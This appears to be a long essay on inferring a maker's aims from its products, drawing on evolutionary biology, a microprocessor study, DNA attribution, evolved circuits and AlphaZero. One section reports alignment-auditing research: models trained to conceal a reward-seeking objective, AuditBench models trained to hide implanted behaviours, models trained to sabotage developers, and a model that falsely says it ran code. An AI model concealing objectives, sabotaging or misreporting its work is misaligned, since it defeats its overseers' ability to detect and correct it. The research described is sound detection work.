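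Selection sometimes favours things that are bad for both the individual and the group. In many animals, including people, a father passes his Y chromosome only to his sons. Hamilton imagined a mutation that made sperm carrying the Y always reach the egg first. A male with this Y would have only sons, who would all carry it, so it would spread until there were hardly any females and the population died out. He calculated that if one male in a thousand carried it at first, and each female had two young, the expected number of females would fall below one by the fifteenth generation.

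*Nasonia* carries real elements of this kind. *Population genetics of a parasitic chromosome* (Beukeboom, 1992) describes one that produces almost entirely female families and another that produces entirely male ones. The second is a small extra chromosome carried in sperm. *The paternal-sex-ratio chromosome of Nasonia* (Werren, 1991) explains that it disables the father's other chromosomes in a fertilised egg, so an egg that would have become a daughter becomes a son. This helps the chromosome spread because males pass it on more reliably than females do.

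The gene's success at getting copied therefore explains more than the good of the species or the good of the individual does, because it accounts for the unmated beetles, the scarcity of male wasps and the destructive chromosomes. Boudry and Leuridan wanted to judge claims about makers by how well they unify the facts, and this explanation does this very well. But reaching it required comparing many species with different mating habits and knowing how each chromosome passes from parent to offspring.

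### By-products

The wasps' sex ratios fit the theory even though wasps probably don't calculate them. *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* reports that, in five species, 66 to 70 per cent of the young from a mother's first hour of laying were male, compared with 14 to 21 per cent over her whole life. Crowded mothers lay fewer eggs each, so the mostly male early eggs make up a larger share of each mother's total. The proportion of males therefore rises with crowding even if no mother responds to her rivals.

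Selection may have favoured laying sons first because of this rise, or only because daughters who emerge without a mate nearby are useless. In the second case, the rise is a by-product. The same study found that lone mothers did not have more sons in species where more mothers usually share a fig, although the theory suggests that they should. The table for fig wasps is therefore better evidence that their behaviour suits their circumstances than that selection favoured it for tracking the number of mothers.

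In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that many features of organisms are by-products of how bodies grow, relics of ancestral body plans or results of chance, and accused biologists of overlooking these possibilities. They compared such features to the tapering triangular spaces beneath the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome set on four round arches leaves spaces between the arches, but the mosaics at St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces to hold the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin said that biologists divide an animal into parts, invent a use for each one, and replace any explanation that fails with another of the same kind.

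Gould and Lewontin gave an example from David Barash's work on mountain bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near a nest while the resident male was away, once before the female had laid and twice afterwards. The resident attacked the model and his mate much more the first time. Barash thought this aggression helped the male avoid raising another male's young, which is a danger only before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the bird may simply have learned that the model was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing some males the model for the first time after the eggs were laid.

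Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the builders of St Mark's had other ways to fill the corners beneath a dome, and may have chosen this one because it gave them good surfaces for mosaics. This is a fair point about the church, since we can't tell whether a feature is a by-product until we know what else the maker could have built.

Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues (2022) found in *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp* that *Nasonia* mothers who run short of sperm have more sons, as we would expect if unfertilised eggs become males. An observer who knew Hamilton's formula but not this by-product of sperm shortage might easily take the extra sons as a sign that the mother had met many rivals.

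### The defence of optimality models

An optimality model lists the options open to an animal, assumes some measure of success, calculates which option scores best and compares it with what the animal does. Critics complained that when a prediction fails, biologists change the model and never give up the belief that the animal is optimal. Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (1990) that the models are meant to test particular ideas about what the options are, what limits them and how each one affects reproduction, not whether the animal is optimal.

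Parker's work on dung flies shows how the aim of natural selection can be read from an organism. A male fertilises more of a female's eggs the longer he mates with her, but each extra minute adds less, and he could spend that time finding another female. Parker measured how quickly the gains diminished and how long a male needed to find and guard a new mate. From these measurements, he calculated that mating should last about 41 minutes, and real flies took about 36. We would have no reason to expect such a close match if the duration were just a by-product of the flies' anatomy.

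A failed prediction can reveal a limit. A *Nasonia* female who has mated with her brother should have fewer sons than usual, for the same reason as inbred fig wasps. Shuker, Reece and colleagues (2004), in *Sib-mating does not lead to facultative sex ratio adjustment*, found that she does not. She may be unable to recognise a brother. *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation* (2004) makes the general point that we need to know the mechanism behind a behaviour to understand how far it is adaptive.

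Parker and Maynard Smith's defence works well for biologists but is less useful to an observer who doesn't yet know what made the animal. They assume that the criterion is reproductive success, then work out the animal's options and limits. An observer who had to infer all three could match almost any behaviour by adjusting one to suit the others, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners suggests.

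### Inferring tasks from the shape of data

In *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space* (2012), Oren Shoval, Uri Alon and colleagues proposed a way to infer from measurements alone what organisms need to do. Suppose a bird needs to crack seeds and catch insects, and each task has one ideal combination of beak length and depth. Each ideal is a point on a graph of length against depth, and the further a bird's beak is from that point, the worse the bird does the task.

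If the ideals are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), a bird at (4, 3) is 5 units from the first and about 6.7 from the second. A bird at (4, 0), on the line between them, is only 4 and 6 units away, so it is better at both tasks. For any point off the line, some point on it is better at both tasks, so selection should leave only birds on the line. With three tasks the birds should fill a triangle, and with four a pyramid. The corners show the ideal shapes, and we can find out what each shape is ideal for by looking at how the animals nearest that corner live.

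Shoval and colleagues found triangles in several sets of measurements, including measurements of Darwin's finches, and biologists later applied the method to other data, including gene activity in tumours. But in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference* (2021), Mengyi Sun and Jianzhi Zhang reported that the standard software often found such shapes in real and simulated data even where selection for tasks had not produced them. One reason is that related species resemble one another, so shared ancestry can produce clusters that look like corners. Another is that researchers can choose how to prepare the data, and may end up with whichever version gives a clear shape.

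Miri Adler, Alon and colleagues rejected the criticism in *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* (2022). They introduced a control that exchanges trait values between close relatives, which keeps the effect of the family tree but breaks up any triangle due to trade-offs. They reported that published results still held under this control. They also pointed to tests that did not rely on the shape alone. In one, from 2015, Avichai Tendler and colleagues found that the shells of ammonites, extinct relatives of squid, filled a pyramid, and that after mass extinctions the survivors' descendants filled much the same pyramid again.

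The ammonites are the best evidence here, because descent from a few survivors would not by itself lead back to the same corners. For the other data, the reply makes the method more credible, but each case still needs checking. Even a genuine triangle can reveal tasks but not why the maker wanted them done, because the geometry holds for any criterion that improves whenever an animal gets better at all its tasks. For example, a breeder who wanted versatile birds for a show would produce the same triangle as natural selection.

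### What people want

Human beings raise a further difficulty because they have aims of their own. Biologists now usually state the criterion of natural selection as *inclusive fitness*, which is roughly how much an individual spreads its genes by having offspring and by helping relatives, weighted by how closely related they are (a sister counts for half). In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why people care so little about this. Nobody had the concept before the twentieth century, and people happily use contraception.

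A creature that wanted only to spread its genes is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving creatures have no young, and would stop eating sweets once they harmed its chances of reproducing. The essay explains that we are not like this because our desires began to evolve long before there were people, in animals that could not work out that eating fat in autumn would help them have young in spring. Evolution could still produce brains that made fat rewarding, because animals with such brains left more offspring. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already enjoyed. Natural selection works in small steps, so it could not rebuild the whole system around one explicit goal.

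Our desires for food, sex, company and status used to lead to reproduction, and we still have them where they often don't. A man who cared only about copies of his genes would donate to sperm banks as often as they let him, but few men want to. Inverse reinforcement learning applied to people would probably suggest that they want meals and friends, which is true of people but would be the wrong answer about the aim of natural selection.

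Human bodies contain strong clues for an observer trying to infer inclusive fitness from humans alone. They devote considerable resources to organs for bearing and feeding children, and childbirth is dangerous enough to be evidence against a maker that cared only about keeping each person alive. Parents also usually do more for their own children than for other people's. A careful observer could probably conclude that reproduction had a lot to do with how people came about.

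Getting from reproduction to inclusive fitness would be much harder, because the observer would need to know enough genetics to see why helping a sister should count for half as much as helping oneself. Contraception, monasteries and music would seem to count against the idea unless the observer knew that human circumstances had changed much faster than human desires. The nearly equal numbers of men and women fit both Arbuthnot's explanation and Fisher's. Arbuthnot, who looked only at humans, saw that reproduction was important and did his arithmetic correctly, but he concluded that the purpose was to preserve the species.

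The history of biology also suggests that the task is hard. People studied one another for thousands of years before Darwin, who drew on fossils, domestic breeding and species from around the world, and biologists took another century to arrive at inclusive fitness. A cleverer observer might need less evidence, but I know of no feature of humans alone that would be as informative as the sex ratios of the beetles and wasps.

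### Whether evolution has an aim

Strictly, natural selection has a criterion but no aim, and even the criterion is not fully unified. Selection between groups and selection between individuals can favour different traits, and so can selection on two chromosomes in the same wasp. One such chromosome destroys its own population, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that evolution aims at the flourishing of organisms. Sober concludes that there is no single kind of trait that selection always promotes.

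The journalist Robert Wright suggested in *Nonzero* (2000) that evolution might nevertheless serve a higher purpose. He compared the history of life to an egg developing into a chicken. The egg changes in a consistent direction, and we readily say that this serves a purpose, which comes from natural selection. Life as a whole has also developed in a direction, towards more complex organisms, then intelligence and ever larger societies. Wright thought this might be a sign of purpose too, without claiming that anything supernatural interferes with natural selection.

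The comparison is weak because we know the purpose of eggs from many generations of chickens but have seen only one history of life. *Full House* (Gould, 1996) gives a simpler explanation of the trend toward greater complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be, so even if complexity changed at random, the complexity of the most complex organisms would rise over time, while most living things stayed simple, as bacteria have.

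Even if somebody started evolution for a reason, we could not infer that reason from the sex ratio of wasps. Hamilton once told an interviewer, half joking, that he rather liked the idea that extraterrestrials had set up the earth as a zoo so that evolution would produce interesting creatures for them to watch. They would have used reproductive success as a means to that end, and need not have cared about it at all.

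## Tests of whether analysis recovers what is already known

Biologists could check what they inferred from beetles and wasps because they already knew a lot about natural selection. Researchers can check a method of inference more directly by applying it to a product that somebody already understands and comparing the result with the known answer. They have done this with a computer chip, engineered DNA, and language models that other researchers had trained to behave oddly.

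### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Many neuroscientists hope that more complete recordings of the brain will show how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that hope on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon and mapped the connections between its 3,510 main transistors, which are electrical switches. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip starting three of its original games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They recorded every transistor and analysed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience.

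Computer science students learn how a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and activates the circuits that carry it out. For example, an adder might add two numbers held in small stores called registers. The processor then fetches the next instruction. A successful analysis would have led towards a description like this.

One standard method is to destroy part of a brain and see which abilities disappear. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games when disabled, and another 186 each stopped only one. Disabling any of the rest made no difference.

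Each of the 186 transistors helps perform a simple operation, such as adding two digits, that any program might use. An analyst who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that some were Donkey Kong transistors and others were Space Invaders transistors. Suppose a fault spoils only those additions that carry a one into the leftmost digit. A game that does such an addition while starting up will fail, while other games will start normally, though they may crash later. Testing other games would probably have given a different list of transistors.

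Donkey Kong also can't explain why any transistor is in the chip, because the game appeared in 1981, after the chip's designers had finished their work. Disabling a part shows what depends on it under the conditions of the experiment, but that may not be its function in Wright's sense. Jonas and Kording note that their results would have meant more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation.

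The other methods had mixed results. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest point on the screen, although they didn't directly set it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A method for tracing influences correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method for summarising all the transistors together picked out the clock signal and the signal for reading or writing memory, which are important but don't reveal that the chip is following instructions.

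A chip may be a poor stand-in for a brain, which is noisier, slower, far more parallel and the product of evolution. Jonas and Kording agree that this calls for care in generalising, but point out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, and they could record or alter any part of it. Brains also tolerate damage better than chips do, so destroying single transistors may be an unfair comparison, but destroying a whole graphics chip would show only where the graphics happen. These differences matter less for inferences about makers, because a chip is the sort of thing a maker might leave behind.

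Another reply is that better methods exist. Jonas and Kording used well-established techniques and accept that newer ones might reveal more. They also say that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. This is fair, but it means that they did not get the right idea from the complete data. They would have needed to know what such machines tend to contain, which people know from building them. The study is also limited because Jonas and Kording knew the answer and chose the analyses themselves, so they showed that these methods can fail, but not how often a newcomer to computers would fail.

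### Tracing engineered DNA to a laboratory

Genetic engineers make many small choices that others could have made differently, such as which genetic switch to use, how to spell a gene (several spellings can produce the same protein) and how to join the pieces (Alley and colleagues, 2020, *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*). Together, these choices form a signature. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, compare this with the case of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". The FBI caught him after he published a manifesto whose odd capitals, hyphens and misspellings resembled those in his earlier letters. Only the combination of these oddities was unique to him.

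A public contest in 2020 tested how well computer programs could recognise such signatures. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) describes its data, which came from 81,833 plasmids (small pieces of DNA that engineers often work with) made by 3,751 laboratories. Contestants received 63,017 of the sequences, with code names for the laboratories that made them. The final ranking depended on how well their programs identified the makers of 11,351 others.

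The best team's first guess was right 81.9 per cent of the time, and its first ten guesses included the right answer 94.9 per cent of the time. Averaging the predictions of the four prizewinners raised these figures to 83.1 and 95.1 per cent. There were 1,314 possible answers, so a random guess would be right less than once in a thousand tries. The organisers kept plasmids with a known common ancestry in the same portion of the data, so the programs couldn't succeed just by matching a plasmid to a modified copy in their training data. The organisers also tested the winning programs on sequences collected after the contest.

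This is strong evidence that a product can identify its maker, but the programs depended on labelled examples of each maker's work. With such examples, even an ordinary search for the most similar sequence found the right laboratory about 65 per cent of the time. Laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids provided too few examples to learn from, so they all went into one category called "Unknown Engineered". A program could correctly choose that category without identifying a laboratory, and it could never name a laboratory that was missing from the examples. The same limit applies to McGrew's use of frequencies from known agents.

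The programs were less good at ruling laboratories out. The combined prizewinners needed a list of 177 candidates to include the right laboratory 99 per cent of the time. Most of the leading programs also gave unreliable probabilities for their guesses, which is a problem for an investigator who wants to combine those probabilities with other evidence.

The contest also assumed that somebody had engineered every sequence. Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution*, warn that such a program could attribute a natural virus or bacterium to an engineer, and that whoever designed an organism may not be the person who misuses it. A program can therefore be very good at telling laboratories apart without being able to tell whether DNA was engineered, or for what purpose.

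### Objectives trained into language models

A language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can test whether an audit would find a hidden objective by training a model to have one and asking other people to look for it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the systems that grade models' answers, even when those systems rewarded the wrong things, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

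This result suggests, but only weakly, that access matters. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without access. The teams may also have differed in skill. And because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, we can't tell which of them it needed.

AI investigators can repeat the test many times without remembering the answer, which people can't do. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent with tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Both kinds of tool were key to success. The researchers had used this test while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar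 one.

AuditBench, a set of models for testing audits, allows broader comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit to it, which made 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about the implanted behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could only talk to the model, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool.

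Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned theirs from example conversations and had stronger training against admitting anything.

The best tool gave the model plain text to continue, without the usual markings of a conversation. It succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts on models trained on documents, probably because continuing plain text resembled their training. Another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model that favoured Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. In these cases, the model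 contained a partial record of how its makers had trained it.

Even good clues didn't always lead to the right answer. One model became peppier as a conversation went on. The investigator received summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one. It also helped the investigators to know that there was a planted behaviour to find. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the investigators knew that they were looking for a preference, and had to work out whether it was for owls, a brand of drink or something else.

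Better tools can greatly improve results. In the original AuditBench experiments, one tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and investigators who had it did worse than those who only talked to the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved version found the behaviour in 83 to 91 per cent of attempts, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the original. This supports the reply that a failed analysis may reflect poor methods, as with the chip. However, these models were all trained on documents, the easier kind to investigate.

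An earlier version of the product can help even more. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models before and after extra training on a narrow subject, using text unrelated to that subject. An AI investigator with this comparison identified the broad aim of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An investigator that could only exchange messages with both versions did so for 39 per cent, even with ten times as many messages. For the finer details, the figures were 30 per cent and 1 per cent.

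These models were probably unusually easy to interpret because every training example concerned the same subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the traces became much weaker and the investigators did poorly. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. Success with a narrowly trained model is therefore weak evidence that an investigator would succeed with one that acquired an objective gradually from varied training.

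Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, experimented on the product itself by retraining models on examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of their parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with fewer changes. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from.

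The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately implanted. The model Qwen3.6 sometimes says it has run code when it hasn't. When retraining could change only 5 per cent of the model's adjustable numbers, it reached 64 per cent of the level that unrestricted retraining produced. For lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, it reached zero per cent. But investigators must already suspect a particular behaviour to use the method, and Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

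Human judgement can also make a difference. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked a researcher working with an AI agent to sort five models, three of which the team had trained to sabotage their developer's work. The researcher sorted all five correctly, while the agent's own report and scores were enough to identify only one of the three saboteurs. The team had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

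### What the successes depended on

Jonas and Kording had a nearly complete record of the chip's activity, yet their methods revealed little about how it works. The DNA contestants did very well with only sequences and a few facts about each plasmid. But choosing from a list of laboratories is much easier than explaining an unfamiliar machine, so these results don't show that examples from known makers are more useful than complete data about the product. A collection of labelled chips might also have made it easy to identify which company made a chip.

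Comparisons within a single task are more reliable, and the one by Minder and colleagues is the clearest. Both investigators examined the same models, but the one that could compare their internal activity with that of earlier versions did much better. The models already contained the information, but the earlier versions were needed to separate the effects of the new training from everything else. Similarly, only someone who had seen Kaczynski's other letters could identify him from the spelling in his manifesto.

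Some audits succeeded through conversation alone. They are the best evidence that the product itself was enough, but they also depended on background knowledge. The investigators were language models trained on a great deal of human writing, and they had some idea of how an assistant normally behaves. Flattery, for example, appeared in many ordinary replies, but without that background the investigators would have had no reason to find it odd.

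The audits also tested whether investigators could find what a model had been trained to do, which is narrower than finding its maker's final aim. An investigator could correctly find that a model favours Russia's interests without knowing why anyone had trained it to. The researchers trained it to test auditing tools, but someone working for Russia could have trained the same model.

### Why the makers were not far above the observers

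A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, and the laboratories in the DNA contest used techniques that other biologists understand. Each of the AuditBench behaviours can be described in a short sentence. It would be hard to run such a test with a far more capable maker, because somebody has to know the right answer and recognise it when an investigator gives it, and nobody may be able to understand the maker's reasons. The maker could supply the answers, but then we would have to trust it.

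Circuits that a computer evolves by trial and error may come closer to the work of a far more capable creator, since no engineer chooses how they work. Researchers can also widen the gap between maker and observer by using a less capable observer. When Minder and colleagues tried a weaker AI investigator, it benefited even more from the internal comparison, which suggests that weaker observers depend more on such help. But that investigator already had the concepts it needed, such as baking cakes and making risky investments, and an observer far less capable than the maker might not.

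## Whether a more capable maker is harder to read

Sober holds that an engineer of limited ability is more predictable than one who can do anything. A builder with only timber and rope can make only a few kinds of bridge, so we can guess roughly what the bridge will look like. If she could build anything, we would have to know what she wanted before we could predict much about her work. This seems to contradict Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), which describes how a player's great ability can make the result of a chess game easier to predict.

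### Predictable wins and unpredictable moves

Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world title. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. He would guess that either player's next move is the one that looks best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of the result. He expects the game will probably end in one of the vast number of positions where Kasparov has won.

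He can predict this because he knows what Kasparov wants. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can predict that a friend will get them to the airport without being able to predict each turn. To predict the arrival, the passenger has to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city.

A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine. If we know the probability of every bounce, we can prove that the ball will reach the bottom. The reader thinks that knowing the probability of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict that he will win, and that we also need to know he is trying to. Strictly, exact probabilities for every possible position would be enough. But nobody has those, and a weak player would make the same rough guesses for Kasparov and his opponent, so in practice we need to know Kasparov's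 aim to predict that he will win.

Sober's claim is about makers whose aims we don't know. Suppose a driver is equally likely to want to visit any of eight places in a town, including the airport and the harbour. If she knows every road, she goes where she wants. If she knows only the road between the airport and the harbour, she goes to whichever of the two is nearer the place she wants to visit. Suppose the airport is nearer for four of the eight places, counting the airport itself.

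| | Knows one road | Knows every road |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she reaches the place she wants | 1/4 | 1 |
| Chance that she ends up at the airport | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Chance that she wanted the airport, if she ends up there | 1/4 | 1 |

Both claims are correct. Her knowledge of the roads makes it easier to predict where she will end up if we know where she wants to go, but harder if we don't, because she could end up in any of eight places instead of two.

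The table also shows that the more able driver's aim is easier to infer afterwards. When she stops at the airport, we know she wanted to be there, whereas the other driver may have wanted to go somewhere else. But we can infer this only if we know which roads each driver knows. If we mistook the driver who knows one road for the one who knows them all, we would be certain that this driver wanted to go to the airport and would be wrong three times in four.

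### Options the observer does not know about

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot infers a person's preferences from her choices but is wrong about which options she was choosing between. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy design catches her eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

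They assume that the chooser is Boltzmann-rational, so that better options are more likely but not certain:

P(choice | aim, options) = exp(β × value of the choice) / Σ exp(β × value of each option)

Each option's value is its value to someone with that aim, and the sum includes every option the chooser had. An observer who leaves out some of these options, or adds others, gets the wrong sum and therefore the wrong likelihood, even if the rest of the calculation is right.

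Suppose a traveller finds a stone channel and wonders whether its builders wanted to move water or to mark a boundary. The traveller thinks the builders could have made only a channel or a wall. Let β be 1. To builders who want water, a channel is worth 3 and a wall nothing, and to builders who want a boundary, the values are the other way round. The probability of a channel is then 0.95 if they wanted water and 0.05 if they wanted a boundary, so the channel favours water by 20 to 1.

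Now suppose the builders knew nine other ways of moving water, all as good as a channel and all useless as boundaries. Builders who wanted water would have chosen a channel only about one time in ten. The probability of a channel is now about 0.10 if they wanted water and 0.03 if they wanted a boundary, which favours water by only 3 to 1. The traveller has the right answer but is much too confident in it. The formula reflects Sober's point about able engineers, because the more ways a maker has of achieving an aim, the less probable any one of them is.

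Freedman and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations. A simulated person showed a robot a route across a grid with lava on some squares, and the robot inferred how the person felt about lava and about long walks. The robot tended to be overconfident when it knew of only some of the person's options, including the best one, and underconfident when it credited the person with extra options that were no better than the best real one.

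### When the errors cancel

In the simulations, the first mistake lowered the robot's average reward by 0.04 points and the second raised it by 0.04, compared with acting on the right option set. A mistake can help because even a correct inference from one route leaves the robot uncertain, and an error may happen to push it towards the truth.

Freedman and colleagues proved that such errors cancel on average under certain conditions. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two option sets, X and Y. Let R(X) be the robot's reward if it interprets the choice as coming from X, and R(Y) its reward if it interprets the choice as coming from Y. If the person really has X and the robot assumes Y, the mistake reduces the reward by R(X) − R(Y). If the person has Y and the robot assumes X, the mistake reduces it by R(Y) − R(X). These amounts add up to zero, so if both situations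 are equally likely, the average loss is zero.

An observer of a far more capable maker can't rely on this result. The proof requires the observer to be as likely to overestimate the maker's options as to underestimate them, but with a large capability gap, the observer will nearly always underestimate them. It also requires the maker to choose the same thing from its actual options as it would from the options the observer thinks it has, but a maker with many more options will often choose one the observer has never thought of.

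The second failure has the advantage of being visible. If the person chooses something that the robot's list of options rules out, the robot can detect that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on some safe way of behaving. But the observer has to accept the evidence. The people who dismissed the idea that the Antikythera mechanism was an astronomical clock, because it seemed too advanced for its date, explained away evidence that its makers could do something thought impossible.

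### Inferring the opposite of the truth

In the worst case, the observer concludes that the maker wanted the opposite of what it actually wanted. Suppose a walker hates lava, and her only two routes cross 10 and 12 squares of it. She takes the first. An observer who knows both routes, and is deciding whether she loses or gains one point per square of lava, should put the odds that she hates it at about 7 to 1. But if the observer thinks her other options crossed only 2 or 4 squares, she seems to have picked the worst route, and the same calculation gives odds of more than 3,000 to 1 that she loves lava.

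The observer can be this wrong only by both imagining better routes that the walker did not have and overlooking the worse route that she rejected. Freedman and colleagues found that when both errors were possible, the average loss was 2.06 points and the highest was 24.7. When the robot imagined a better option but overlooked none of the real ones, the average was 0.23 and the highest was 1.6.

The human retina could mislead an observer in this way. A retina without a blind spot was probably never available to natural selection, and the retinas it eliminated were mostly worse ones that have left no trace. Someone who compared our retina only with better designs might conclude that its maker wanted a blind spot.

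If a maker can do everything we can think of, and more, and it chooses well, its choice will serve its aim at least as well as anything on our list. This rules out the worst case, in which the choice looks like the worst option even to someone who considers the true aim. We may still be overconfident or favour the wrong aim. The most misleading makers are very able in some ways and surprisingly limited in others, as natural selection is.

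Freedman and colleagues recommend that observers assume a large option set when in doubt, because this makes the worst case less likely. The advice is sensible for a robot with a list of possible routes, but nobody can add an option they haven't conceived of. Their simulations also covered only 24 cases for each kind of mistake, with option sets mostly drawn at random. When they gave the simulated person a realistic bias, so that she considered only routes ending at the square marked as the goal, the robot's inference was very poor because it wrongly assumed she had rejected one particular route. Skalse and Abate later proved that any mistake about how actions lead to outcomes can produce a large error, which also suggests that observers shouldn't count on errors cancelling.

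### Thompson's circuit

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described a circuit that used options most engineers would have excluded. He wanted it to tell a 1 kilohertz signal from a 10 kilohertz one. He had a computer evolve the circuit on a ten-by-ten block of cells in a reconfigurable chip, rather than designing it himself. Over thousands of generations, the program tried each candidate on the real chip, kept the better ones and made variants of them. Thompson did not provide a clock, the regular pulse that engineers normally use to keep the parts of a digital circuit in step.

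The final circuit separated the signals. To find out which cells it needed, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and checked whether it still worked. Fixing many of them made no difference. But the circuit performed worse when he fixed some cells that had no apparent connection to the output. He suggested that these cells were influencing their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic effects. Engineers usually try to suppress such effects, so they would not consider a circuit that depends on them. The program scored each circuit only on how well it separated the signals, so a circuit could use any behaviour of the chip that helped.

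Someone with only the wiring diagram would have dismissed those cells as useless leftovers. The program wasn't cleverer than an electronics engineer, but it could test thousands of circuits on real silicon without understanding any of them. Thompson discovered by experimenting on the circuit that the cells mattered, which required no theory of how they worked. Explaining them was harder, and an analysis he published with Paul Layzell in 1999 left part of the circuit's behaviour unexplained. Thompson already knew the circuit's function because he had chosen it.

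### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. Its thinking is still at least partly familiar to us. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports finding many human chess concepts in its internal activity. People and AlphaZero presumably arrived at the same concepts because they were solving the same problem.

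Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes the method. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns associated with its plans. They kept patterns that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another program could learn from examples. They then turned each pattern into a set of chess puzzles. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concept.

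All four grandmasters improved. One found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles before the lesson and in two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, this grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on a different square, where a black pawn could attack it, and planned to retreat to the natural square afterwards. This seemingly wasteful detour tempts the pawn forward, which weakens the protection of Black's king. In one line of play, White can then sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever".

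This shows that even the best human players can overlook a stronger player's reasons and then understand them when someone points them out, but not that they could understand most of AlphaZero's reasons. The researchers had kept only concepts that another program could learn, and they used only a few puzzles for each concept. With a different concept, one grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move before the lesson and missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

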